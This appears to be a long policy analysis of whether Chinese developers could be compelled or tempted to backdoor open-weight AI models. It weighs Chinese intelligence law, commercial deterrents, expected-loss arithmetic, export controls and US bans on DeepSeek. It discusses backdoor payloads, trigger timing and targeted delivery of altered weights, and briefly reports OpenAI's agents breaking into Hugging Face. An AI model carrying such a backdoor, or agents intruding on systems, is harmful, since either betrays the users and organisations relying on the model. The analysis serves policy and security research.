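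A developer that received an order would have to keep it secret. Article 29 punishes leaks about intelligence work, and the 2015 National Security Law separately requires organizations to keep state secrets, according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*. This secrecy removes a commercial reason to refuse. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would weaken a locked iPhone, and Apple fought it publicly until the FBI withdrew. Apple's customers could see it defending them. If DeepSeek refused a secret order, its customers would never find out, so it would face the consequences of refusing without gaining any trust.

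### Technical support and vulnerability reports

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot run hosted services, so the duty very likely applies to them. *China national security laws implications beyond borders*, from the American research organization CNA, lists access to foreign firms' data and encryption keys among the actions that China's national security laws could justify.

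A hosted service can easily hand over data, but a developer has none to give from a model running on a customer's machines. An agency that wanted help with published weights would have to ask the developer to change the model itself. The developer would have a decent objection, because the Cybersecurity Law also forbids suppliers of network products from installing malicious programs.

The draft of China's Data Security Law required authorities to follow "strict approval procedures" when they seek data from companies. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that this could be a step toward limiting Article 14. An approval procedure might slow an agency down, but the draft article covers requests for data, not tampering with a product.

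A 2021 Chinese regulation on software vulnerabilities may be more useful to an intelligence agency than the power to order a backdoor. Companies must report security holes in their own network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and face restrictions on publishing details before a fix is ready. The state can therefore learn of an accidental flaw before most users do. If Alibaba's engineers found a serious hole in a Qwen coding tool, an agency that saw the report could exploit it without asking anyone to plant a backdoor. The regulation covers hardware and software but doesn't mention model weights, so it's unclear whether a developer would have to report strange behavior like the Beijing upload.

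In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used by programs across the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The following month, Chinese media reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had been slow to tell the ministry about the flaw.

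In 2026, Z.ai removed its public list of software flaws, a smaller example of a company changing what it discloses to suit the state. Z.ai says every flaw on the list was already public, so the removal protected no secret and the company lost little beyond some good publicity. Colville doesn't report that officials ordered the removal, and Z.ai may just have been cautious. A developer that gives up openness when it has little to lose might still resist an order that would put its customers at risk.

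These rules could also lower $d$, the chance of discovery. A Chinese researcher who found a backdoor in Kimi might have to tell the authorities first and could not safely publish the trigger. Victims in China would face similar limits. Colville points out that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the victim told the public before OpenAI did. A victim in Germany could still speak freely about a Chinese model, so the effect on $d$ depends on who finds the evidence.

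### Whether a company could lawfully refuse

Most of the legal argument concerns Huawei, which in 2018 submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to the FCC. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets the authorities demand a backdoor and that intelligence agents cannot make a company act against its legitimate interests. It also argued that China's intelligence law doesn't apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) compares these claims with the views of outside lawyers.

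The text gives the first two claims some support. Article 7 requires help "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to protect organizations' legitimate rights and interests. Article 19 forbids the agencies to exceed their powers, and Article 27 lets anyone report or sue an agency that does.

Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, called Zhong Lun's argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Wang Congwei, of the Beijing firm Jingshi, said that Huawei "cannot refuse". But Wang was referring to help with security needs and investigations, and Yang reports his view alongside other lawyers' comments about requests for data stored in China. A company might be unable to withhold stored records and still have an argument against sabotaging its own product.

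The FCC found no apparent limit on the kind of help Article 7 covers. It dismissed Huawei's narrower reading partly because of the company's closeness to the Chinese government, according to Daily Journal's *FCC Designates Huawei As National Security Threat* (2020). It added that the legal risk supported its decision even if the law could be read more benignly. The FCC was deciding whether American subsidies should pay for Huawei equipment, so it did not need to predict how a Chinese court would rule on an order to plant a backdoor.

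Huawei also relied on Clifford Chance, a London firm that reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion and called it sound. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* quotes the review's disclaimer that the review should not be treated as a legal opinion on Chinese law. The paper also identifies one of the Zhong Lun opinion's two Chinese authors as a Communist Party member and notes that lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. The opinion is therefore poor evidence of what independent Chinese lawyers think, although its reading of the articles could still be correct.

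Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, rejects Zhong Lun's opinion on the more basic ground that Chinese courts "do not operate as a check on the state" (quoted by Reynolds in *US Legal Expert*). A company could have the better legal argument and still find no court willing to enforce it. According to *Huawei* (2019), Clarke also objected that the opinion ignored what provincial and local governments might demand.

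In a rebuttal submitted in November 2019, Huawei argued that it could sue the government if officials forced it to install spyware. It cited a public directory of millions of cases in which firms had challenged administrative decisions. Those cases show that companies do sue officials, but a secret intelligence order is a very different kind of decision. An anonymous partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path", and Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request except by leaving the country. Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare, so the lack of a published precedent is normal.

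Some specialists outside China are more sympathetic to Huawei's reading. Jacques deLisle, of the University of Pennsylvania, gave the FCC a statement that, by Clarke's own account, largely supported the company. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who translates Chinese legislation, has argued that foreign critics read too much into Article 7. But he has also argued that the wording matters little because the state has other ways to get what it wants.

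Carlsson reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She thinks companies find it hard to refuse because of custom and the Party's power, which the 2017 law merely confirmed. If so, settling the legal meaning of Article 7 would not change $R$ very much.

Moving abroad would not help much either. Clarke argues that a Chinese parent company has to obey the authorities and can make its foreign subsidiary do the same. Moonshot's planned business in Singapore would therefore give customers little protection, particularly if engineers in China still train the weights.

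### Pressure outside the law

A government can make refusal expensive without citing any intelligence law. The FCC mentions control of subsidies as well as outright threats. Developers also need regulators' approval to offer AI chatbots to the Chinese public, and mainland companies must file with China's securities regulator to list in Hong Kong. Moonshot hopes to raise up to \$5 billion there in early 2027. An unexplained delay of a few months could easily cost it more than the \$38 million to \$96 million expected loss from a narrow backdoor.

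Alibaba's case shows how large such costs can be. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, regulators halted the stock listing of Ant Group, a payments company about one-third owned by Alibaba. Ant had planned to raise more than \$34 billion. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about \$2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. Ma largely withdrew from public life, and by the end of 2021 Alibaba's American shares had lost more than half their value.

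Regulators had genuine concerns about Ant's lending and Alibaba's treatment of merchants, and a slowing economy also hurt the shares. Nobody has publicly connected these events with an intelligence request. But the fine alone was about 24 times the \$116 million expected loss from the narrow payload in the worked example. Alibaba's directors will remember that fine if an official ever asks them to cooperate.

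The state also owns small stakes in some of these companies. A state-backed fund holds voting shares in DeepSeek, and the state-owned phone company China Mobile has invested in Moonshot. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that a state fund had taken 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Such stakes, often called golden shares, can come with a board seat and a say in what the business publishes. They give officials a regular way to talk to management, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used one to influence how a model is trained.

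The state can also put pressure on individuals. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported the same year that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The apparent aim was to stop trade secrets from leaving China, but someone who can't travel also has fewer chances to tell a foreign journalist about a secret order.

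Colin Hawes, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks outsiders exaggerate the Chinese Communist Party's control over private companies. Hawes (2022) argues that private and state-owned firms regularly resist orders that threaten their commercial interests, partly because officials are corrupt and divided. He found that the number of private firms with a Party committee fell by about 400,000, or 21 percent, between 2017 and 2019. In a 2010 survey, almost 70 percent of business owners who belonged to the Party were also the Party secretaries of their own companies.

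This is evidence that not every Chinese company does whatever Beijing wants. But a firm risks much less by neglecting anti-corruption campaigns or skipping Party meetings than by defying a security agency. The committee figures also end before the crackdown on Alibaba. We can learn more from them about routine politics than about the rare request that a company's leaders believe they can't ignore.

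### How commercial stakes could still matter

A company that can't refuse an agency's demand can still try to talk the agency out of it. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* (2025) quotes an interview with Eva Dou, who wrote a book about Huawei. Dou said that Huawei had resisted close ties with Beijing because its founder, Ren Zhengfei, feared losing its competitive edge, though it still had to meet national-security requirements. A developer could similarly warn an agency that a broad backdoor would probably be discovered and ruin a company the government wants to succeed.

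That warning is much less persuasive for a narrow backdoor. If the company admits that discovery is only 1 percent likely, its estimated loss of \$116 million may look small to an agency pursuing a foreign weapons program. The company's commercial arguments are therefore strongest against the payloads it would already have the most reason to avoid.

The company might also struggle to find the right official to persuade. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* stresses that the law keeps military intelligence under the Central Military Commission, separate from the civilian agencies. A ministry that wants Qwen to succeed abroad may have no influence over a military order, or may never hear of it.

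Delay could work better than open refusal. Developers release new models every few months, so an engineering team could claim that a trigger had failed its tests and would have to wait for the next version. By then the target might have switched to a competitor's model, which would make the backdoor less valuable to the agency.

A company could also build the backdoor badly on purpose, but the agency can download the published weights and test the trigger itself. Poor work is commercially risky too, because although a trigger that fails to fire would protect customers, one that fires too often could expose the company to the scandal it was trying to avoid.

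A secret order also needs engineers who will carry it out and keep quiet. Suppose $n$ people know about it, and each has a probability $s$ of revealing it in any given year. If they act independently, the chance of a leak within $t$ years is

$$1-(1-s)^{nt}$$

| People who know | Yearly chance that each reveals it | Chance of a leak in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 10 | 1% | 63% |

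These probabilities are invented, but even the lower result is well above the 1 percent chance of discovery assumed for the narrow payload. A credible witness could also establish intent, which examining the weights rarely can. If $L$ were \$20 billion and a leak led to firm blame, a 6 percent chance of a leak would add about \$1.2 billion to the expected loss.

An agency can limit how many people know about the backdoor, since one or two engineers could prepare a limited set of poisoned examples without telling most of their colleagues. It could also bypass management and pressure a single employee. A US counterintelligence bulletin, NCSC (2023), warns that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals employed by American firms in China to assist intelligence work. Fear of prison would presumably keep many people quiet, but someone who later moves abroad could still talk.

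### No known order

Nobody has publicly identified an order from the Chinese state to backdoor an AI model. Even the US Department of Homeland Security's order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies is based on what the state could do. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the department cited the Chinese government's extensive legal access to private companies' infrastructure and said the models may contain malware. The reported grounds don't include a specific instruction to DeepSeek.

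Huawei has been scrutinized for much longer, and its record is similar. The Internet Governance Project's *Let's have an honest conversation about Huawei* (2019) claims that none of the previous decade's Chinese cyber-espionage problems had relied on the target using Huawei products. Hawes cites a 2019 Los Angeles Times investigation in which American intelligence officials privately admitted they had no hard evidence for the most serious claims about Chinese control of the company. Those findings count against the idea that Beijing routinely turns its exporters' products into spying tools, though they can't rule out an operation that stayed secret.

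The lack of a known order to an AI developer is much weaker evidence, because the law would require everyone involved to hide it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such an order exists, and that an existing order would have had a 10 percent chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18\%$$

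The silence gives no reason to raise the estimate either.

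## Beijing's own stake in trusted open models

A government that can order a backdoor may still decide against it. China's leaders present open-weight models as proof that the country shares its technology, and they would lose much of the goodwill this earns them if one of the models turned out to spy on its users. If that prospect restrains Beijing, the deterrent could survive even where a company cannot refuse a government order.

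### What Beijing gains

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. In his keynote, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programs over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

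The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Seven more countries, among them Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on July 31 (Fudan University, 2026). Shanghai plans to use the headquarters to promote open-source AI, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

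Premier Li Qiang made a similar pitch on November 3 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, whose theme was open source. He called for "trusted and controllable" technology and promised to respect other countries' reasonable concerns about cybersecurity, according to the official summary, *李强出席2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式并发表主旨演讲* (伍 and 商, 2026). UDN's *李強烏鎮峰會提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026) reports that he also listed data poisoning among the risks that could damage social stability and trust.

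China's Global Data Security Initiative of 2020 says technology suppliers should not install backdoors in their products to obtain users' data illegally or to control their systems. The word "illegally" leaves some room for an operation that Chinese law permits. A government planning a backdoor could make the same promises, but having made them publicly would make a proven backdoor more embarrassing.

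Beijing also has material reasons to want foreigners to trust Chinese models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) suggests that people who build on Qwen may send more business to Chinese cloud companies, and that cheap open models undercut American developers' prices. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She expects WAICO to steer developing countries toward that technology, but won't believe the effort is making progress until a broader range of countries joins.

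The government also wants AI used throughout its own economy. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The plan supports open-source projects with international influence and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work.

Beijing has a defensive reason to keep the weights free of backdoors. If a Chinese factory runs the same Qwen file as a German one, a foreign intelligence agency that discovered a backdoor's trigger could use it against the Chinese factory. But the danger is small for a trigger that only one foreign company would ever use, and a developer could give Chinese customers a separate version.

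### Foreign models built on Chinese weights

Some governments have funded national models built on Chinese ones. The Japanese government's AI program, Geniac, helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten launched in March 2026 as the country's largest model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was adapted from DeepSeek V3. Another Geniac model, from the Japanese lab Abeja, is built on Qwen, as is Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion.

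Poorer countries use Chinese weights too. In Uganda, the former Google scientist Ernest Mwebaze used Qwen to make Sunflower, which gives farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled those languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026).

The projects in Japan and Singapore can keep running the weights they already have, whatever Beijing does. They depend on China only for new versions, and they can look elsewhere for those. Earlier versions of Sea-Lion used models from Meta and Google, so Singapore has already changed suppliers at least once.

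Beijing therefore gains influence only as long as other governments keep choosing Chinese releases. It can use that influence openly, by offering new models to friendly countries first or by withholding them, and would lose it if a backdoor were discovered. But adoption also makes backdoors more tempting to Beijing's intelligence services, because a Japanese government model built on DeepSeek, for example, is an attractive target.

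### How far the damage would spread

If a backdoor were discovered in one Chinese model, every Chinese developer could lose sales. The company responsible would have no reason to consider its competitors' losses, but the state would, since a collapse in foreign demand would damage an industry it is trying to build.

Some evidence suggests that distrust spreads this way. Lenovo's shares fell sharply after Bloomberg's story about Supermicro, although the story didn't accuse Lenovo of anything. Foreign governments also tend to discuss "Chinese models" as a group. A buyer who needs a cheap model may distinguish between Chinese developers, but would have trouble checking whether Kimi was any safer than Qwen after a backdoor scandal.

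The earlier estimates of $L$ for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba add up to between \$42 billion and \$102 billion. Suppose all three lost as much as if each had planted the backdoor itself, and each lost \$2 billion if there was only suspicion. With the same chances of discovery and blame as before, the expected losses are:

| | One developer's loss | All three developers' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Broad payload | \$3.7–12.4 billion | \$13.8–31.8 billion |
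| Narrow payload | \$38–96 million | \$132–252 million |

Counting the whole group roughly triples the expected loss, but for the narrow payload that loss is still well below the \$1 billion benefit assumed earlier. The table leaves out smaller developers and diplomatic damage. If these further losses occurred only when blame was firm, they would have to cost Beijing roughly \$370 billion to \$430 billion to close the gap. In his Shanghai speech, Xi valued China's core AI industries at at least 1 trillion yuan (about \$150 billion).

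A government might still value its reputation that highly, since some of what it wants from AI diplomacy has no market price. But Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, doubts that Beijing will spend as much on helping poorer countries with AI as it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its global infrastructure program, because the government is short of revenue. That forecast doesn't suggest that China's leaders would give up almost anything for goodwill.

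### Agencies with different interests

The decision may also depend on who in Beijing makes it. Diplomats and trade officials benefit when foreigners adopt Qwen, while the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, presumably earns its standing from the secrets it collects. If its officers counted only a tenth of the \$252 million expected loss from a narrow backdoor, they would put the cost at about \$25 million.

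The United States has had the same conflict. Its technology companies depended on foreign trust long before Chinese AI developers did, yet reports based on the Snowden documents suggested the NSA had planted the weakness in Dual EC. After the leaks, an American think tank estimated that US cloud companies could lose \$21.5 billion to \$35 billion over three years. Brazil gave Sweden's Saab a \$4.5 billion fighter-jet contract, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA problem had ruined Boeing's chances. If American spies were willing to take that risk, there's little reason to assume Chinese spies would refuse.

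China's intelligence and diplomatic efforts have interfered with each other before. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States just before Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due in Beijing, and he postponed the trip. China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. President Biden considered it a spy balloon and later said that Xi Jinping hadn't known where it was.

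Even the civilian agencies that handle AI are not united. The cyberspace regulator has run the Wuzhen conference from the start, while the city of Shanghai leads the World AI Conference with the foreign ministry's help, and Sheehan sees some bureaucratic competition between them. Homeland Security News Wire says Beijing speaks on open models "not with one voice". Xi encouraged open source without conditions, but the planning ministry tied it to compliance systems.

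Xi could settle such a conflict, because he heads both the military and the Communist Party's national security commission. A plan to put a flaw in every program that Qwen writes would probably reach someone senior enough to worry about the whole AI industry, but a plan for a backdoor aimed at one foreign laboratory might not. Its planners could describe it as a routine operation with a 1 percent chance of discovery, and officials in the Commerce Ministry might never get to object.

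### War or a severe crisis

Trust in Chinese models would be worth much less to Beijing during a war over Taiwan. The United States and its allies would probably cut off Chinese AI services even if no one had found a backdoor. Sabotaging a port or a power company could also be worth far more to Beijing than in peacetime.

US officials believe China is already preparing for such a crisis. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. The group had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Many of the targets had little value for ordinary spying, which is partly why the agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. China denies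 any involvement.

If the attribution is right, Volt Typhoon is good evidence that the Chinese state would set up access to systems years before needing it. It is weaker evidence on whether the state would sacrifice its own exporters. The hackers got in through weaknesses in equipment that was often American, including old Cisco and Netgear routers, and then used the victims' own administrative tools to avoid notice. No Chinese company lost customers over a product that had let them in. An agency that can reach a water utility this way also gains less from a backdoor in Qwen.

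A backdoor for wartime has an awkward feature: the developer has to plant it in peacetime, when trust is still valuable. Let $p$ be the chance of a severe crisis while people are still using the model, $W$ the average value of the sabotage if the crisis comes, $d$ the chance that someone discovers the backdoor first, and $N$ the average national loss from that discovery. Planting it pays on average if

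$$p \times W > d \times N$$

For the narrow payload, $d \times N$ was \$132 million to \$252 million. With a 5 percent chance of a crisis, $W$ has to exceed about \$2.6 billion to \$5 billion. Shutting down a major port during an invasion could easily be worth that, but $W$ also depends on the chance that the port uses the model at all. With the 4.5 percent chance of success from the earlier example, a successful attack would have to be worth roughly \$59 billion to \$112 billion.

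An agency could improve those odds by targeting any water company or port instead of a particular one, though more people would then be able to find the backdoor. The agency would also need a new backdoor in each release, because a company may switch to a newer model within months, whereas Volt Typhoon could stay in a network for years.

The attacker also needs a way to trigger the backdoor at the right moment. The "Sleeper Agents" models responded to a year in the prompt, and a later date could serve as a trigger, but nobody training a model in 2026 knows when a crisis will start. It would be easier to send the trigger to an agent that reads email or web pages, but the backdoor might never fire if the victim had cut the agent off from outside messages.

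Even in a war, Beijing would want to keep some customers. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, might stay neutral. Both helped found WAICO, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* and Xinhua. If a Chinese model sabotaged a Japanese port, their governments would have to wonder what it could do to their own ports. A leadership that thought it was fighting for Taiwan would probably accept that loss of trust.

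### How firm the commitment to openness is

Beijing's stake in open models also depends on whether it continues to want them. Xi's speech contains a single line on open source, which Sheehan reads as restating existing policy. Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan takes as a hint that the plan could change too. Webster argues that China hasn't decided how to balance openness against control, and he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could sway that decision.

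In July the Commerce Ministry was already talking with China's big technology companies about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including open-weight ones, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a license for some and could not export others at all.

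ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model's weights and other core technology would need a license if the model passed any one of three thresholds:

- at least $10^{26}$ calculations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20, and the largest training runs were about a fifth of that size. The second already covers Kimi K3, and the third is vague enough to cover many smaller models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, covering only large or top-ranked models trained on "important data", a legal category of information that could harm national security if leaked. If that reading is right, the rule might not cover many open-weight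 models.

The draft wouldn't end open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government says exports involving open-source AI will be streamlined, for example through automatic licenses. But new weights aren't public until they are released, so a developer could still need permission first. The ministry says it wants to stop hostile groups from using the technology against infrastructure and government systems. That concern is about what others might do with Chinese models, and it doesn't show how much the ministry values foreign users' trust.

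Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 5, although the model had scored 81 on the company's own cybersecurity test, up from 33 for its predecessor. Colville reports that Moonshot had removed dangerous material from the training data. The release suggests that officials still tolerate very capable open models. Moonshot may also have been hurrying to publish before the rule takes effect, since ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology rewards companies that do so.

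Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on November 16 without releasing the weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, enough to pass the draft's second threshold. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships. Ding and Anderson mention the decision to withhold the weights alongside other steps Chinese developers took after the government's proposal, such as Tencent's removal of some hacking abilities from its latest model.

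The proposal probably doesn't explain Alibaba's choice. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba has kept the weights of its top Qwen models closed since late 2025. The draft appeared almost a year later. Alibaba says it will release smaller versions of Qwen4 soon. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes closed releases by Alibaba and Z.ai in the spring to a simpler cause, the companies' need to make money. Commercial pressure could therefore shrink the open part of China's AI industry even if Beijing didn't change its policy.

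### Whether less openness would weaken the restraint

On balance, closing the best models would weaken the deterrent against backdoors, mainly by making them harder to find. Outsiders can't scan weights they don't have, and a developer can quickly replace a hosted model. Alibaba might have more to lose from a scandal if it sold all access to Qwen4-Max itself, but the lower chance of discovery could outweigh this. If closing the model doubled the potential loss and cut the chance of discovery from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the expected loss would fall by 60 percent.

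A hosted service would also remove much of the need for a backdoor, since an agency could ask Alibaba for the text its customers had sent.

Licensing could make targeted sabotage easier where a foreign customer still receives a copy of the weights. On the draft's registration form, exporters are asked to state the recipient, the user and the intended use. Unlike a public download, a private delivery would let someone planting a backdoor know who the customer is and send them an altered copy. The customer might have no public release to check the copy's checksum against.

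A Commerce Ministry export license would strengthen the restraint, because Beijing would find it harder to blame a careless company if the licensed model later proved to have a backdoor. Officials who sign the licenses might demand assurances from the intelligence agencies, though an agency running a secret operation could hide it from them.

The restraint would weaken further if Beijing planned to give up on open models altogether. Like Klein and Leffler's seller in its final period, it would have no later releases whose reputation it needed to protect. A partial retreat seems more likely, with Alibaba publishing small Qwen models and selling the best one as a service. Researchers could still inspect the small models, but the foreign companies most worth spying on might use the one that outsiders can't examine.

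## How bans and presumed guilt weaken the deterrent

A penalty deters a company only if the company can avoid it by behaving well. When a foreign government bans a Chinese developer from a market for being Chinese, the developer loses that market whether or not it plants a backdoor, so the ban gives it no reason to avoid planting one. Only the marginal deterrent still restrains the developer, meaning the further losses it would suffer if caught, beyond those that suspicion and bans have already caused.

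In the original worked example, a developer stood to lose \$50 billion if people concluded that it had planted a backdoor. Suppose \$20 billion of that came from markets that governments now close to it regardless of what it does, so that $L$ falls to \$30 billion. If nothing else changes, the expected loss from the broad payload, in billions of dollars, is

$$0.5 \times (0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 2) = 9.4$$

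That is \$6 billion less than before, but the developer would still refuse, because the payload is worth only \$1 billion to it. Governments would have to close off \$48 billion of the \$50 billion before the broad payload broke even.

The narrow payload is much closer to that point. Its expected loss drops from \$116 million to \$76 million. The earlier operation against a single company was worth \$90 million on average, so planting that backdoor would leave the developer better off after the bans, but not before them.

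Developers usually have to guess whether a ban is coming. Write $M$ for the value of the markets a government could close, $q_c$ for the chance that it closes them after catching the developer, and $q_0$ for the chance that it closes them anyway. The part of this value that still gives the developer a reason to behave is

$$(q_c - q_0)\,M$$

If a government is certain to ban a guilty developer but also has a 60 percent chance of banning an innocent one, backdooring a model puts only \$8 billion of a \$20 billion market at stake.

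### The order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has gone furthest against a single developer. Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed an order against DeepSeek on July 24, 2026, but the department did not make it public until October 19, according to MeriTalk. He used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets him exclude a supplier on the recommendation of an interagency council.

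Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved-product lists and online marketplaces, and must remove any DeepSeek products they already have. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which includes American companies' tools built on DeepSeek's weights. The order applies to departments such as Treasury, State and Justice but not to national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes separate orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence, which give no reasons and cover third-party products more narrowly.

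The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many government contractors must also make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them on a contract. Contractors have three business days to report any they find.

An agency can request an exception in writing within 60 days of the order, for example if it needs a product for mission-critical work. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, decides whether to grant it. If the 60 days are counted from July 24, they ended on September 22, almost four weeks before the order became public. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days.

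Only agencies can apply for an exception, so DeepSeek can't get one by letting someone inspect its weights. The 2018 act gives a company 30 days to contest a recommendation against it, and ExecutiveGov reports that the secretary will review the order every year. But most of DHS's reasons have little to do with how DeepSeek trains its models. The department objects that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to private companies' systems, and that the hosted service collects personal information. It also fears that federal employees or vendors will type sensitive material into DeepSeek's apps.

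One sentence in the order does concern the models, which Mullin wrote "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". As evidence, he cited research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK, but a flaw in an app doesn't show what is in the weights. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* stresses that these are risks and that the US has not publicly established that DeepSeek transferred government data or deliberately embedded malware.

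An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own isolated servers would therefore avoid nearly every danger DHS describes, yet it would still have to delete the weights. The ban may be a sensible way to protect federal data, since nobody can certify the weights and agencies have other models, but it gives DeepSeek no reward for keeping its weights free of backdoors.

### Bans that came earlier

Many governments restricted DeepSeek before anyone could have examined its R1 model closely. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, eight days after R1's release, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia had imposed restrictions by mid-February. Inside Global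 Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) compares the officials' concerns to those behind the earlier federal rule against Huawei equipment, but describes the response as remarkably fast.

Virginia's governor cited technical evidence against DeepSeek. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists unencrypted data transmission and a failure to block harmful prompts among his reasons, alongside possible access by the Chinese government. DeepSeek could fix the first two problems in its software, but it would still be under Chinese jurisdiction.

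Allied governments had similar worries. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 because of its data collection, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In December 2025, the US Congress passed a law barring the DeepSeek application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The law makes exceptions for national security and research, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

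Alibaba faces a different kind of exclusion. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and the search company Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Companies are listed for ties to China's military, so Alibaba can't get off the list by showing that its Qwen models have no backdoor.

### Accusations and threats of wider bans

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese developers of "malicious distillation", which means secretly training their models on the output of American ones. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

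This advisory accuses developers of misconduct, so in principle an honest developer could have stayed off the list. But it covers so many of China's leading developers that foreign buyers may conclude they all behave the same way. If buyers already believe a developer steals with Beijing's knowledge, it has less reputation to protect.

The distillation accusation had led to few formal penalties by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to the companies on it, but being listed does not necessarily drive customers away. Z.ai was already on the list under its older name, Zhipu, and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf still integrated its models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

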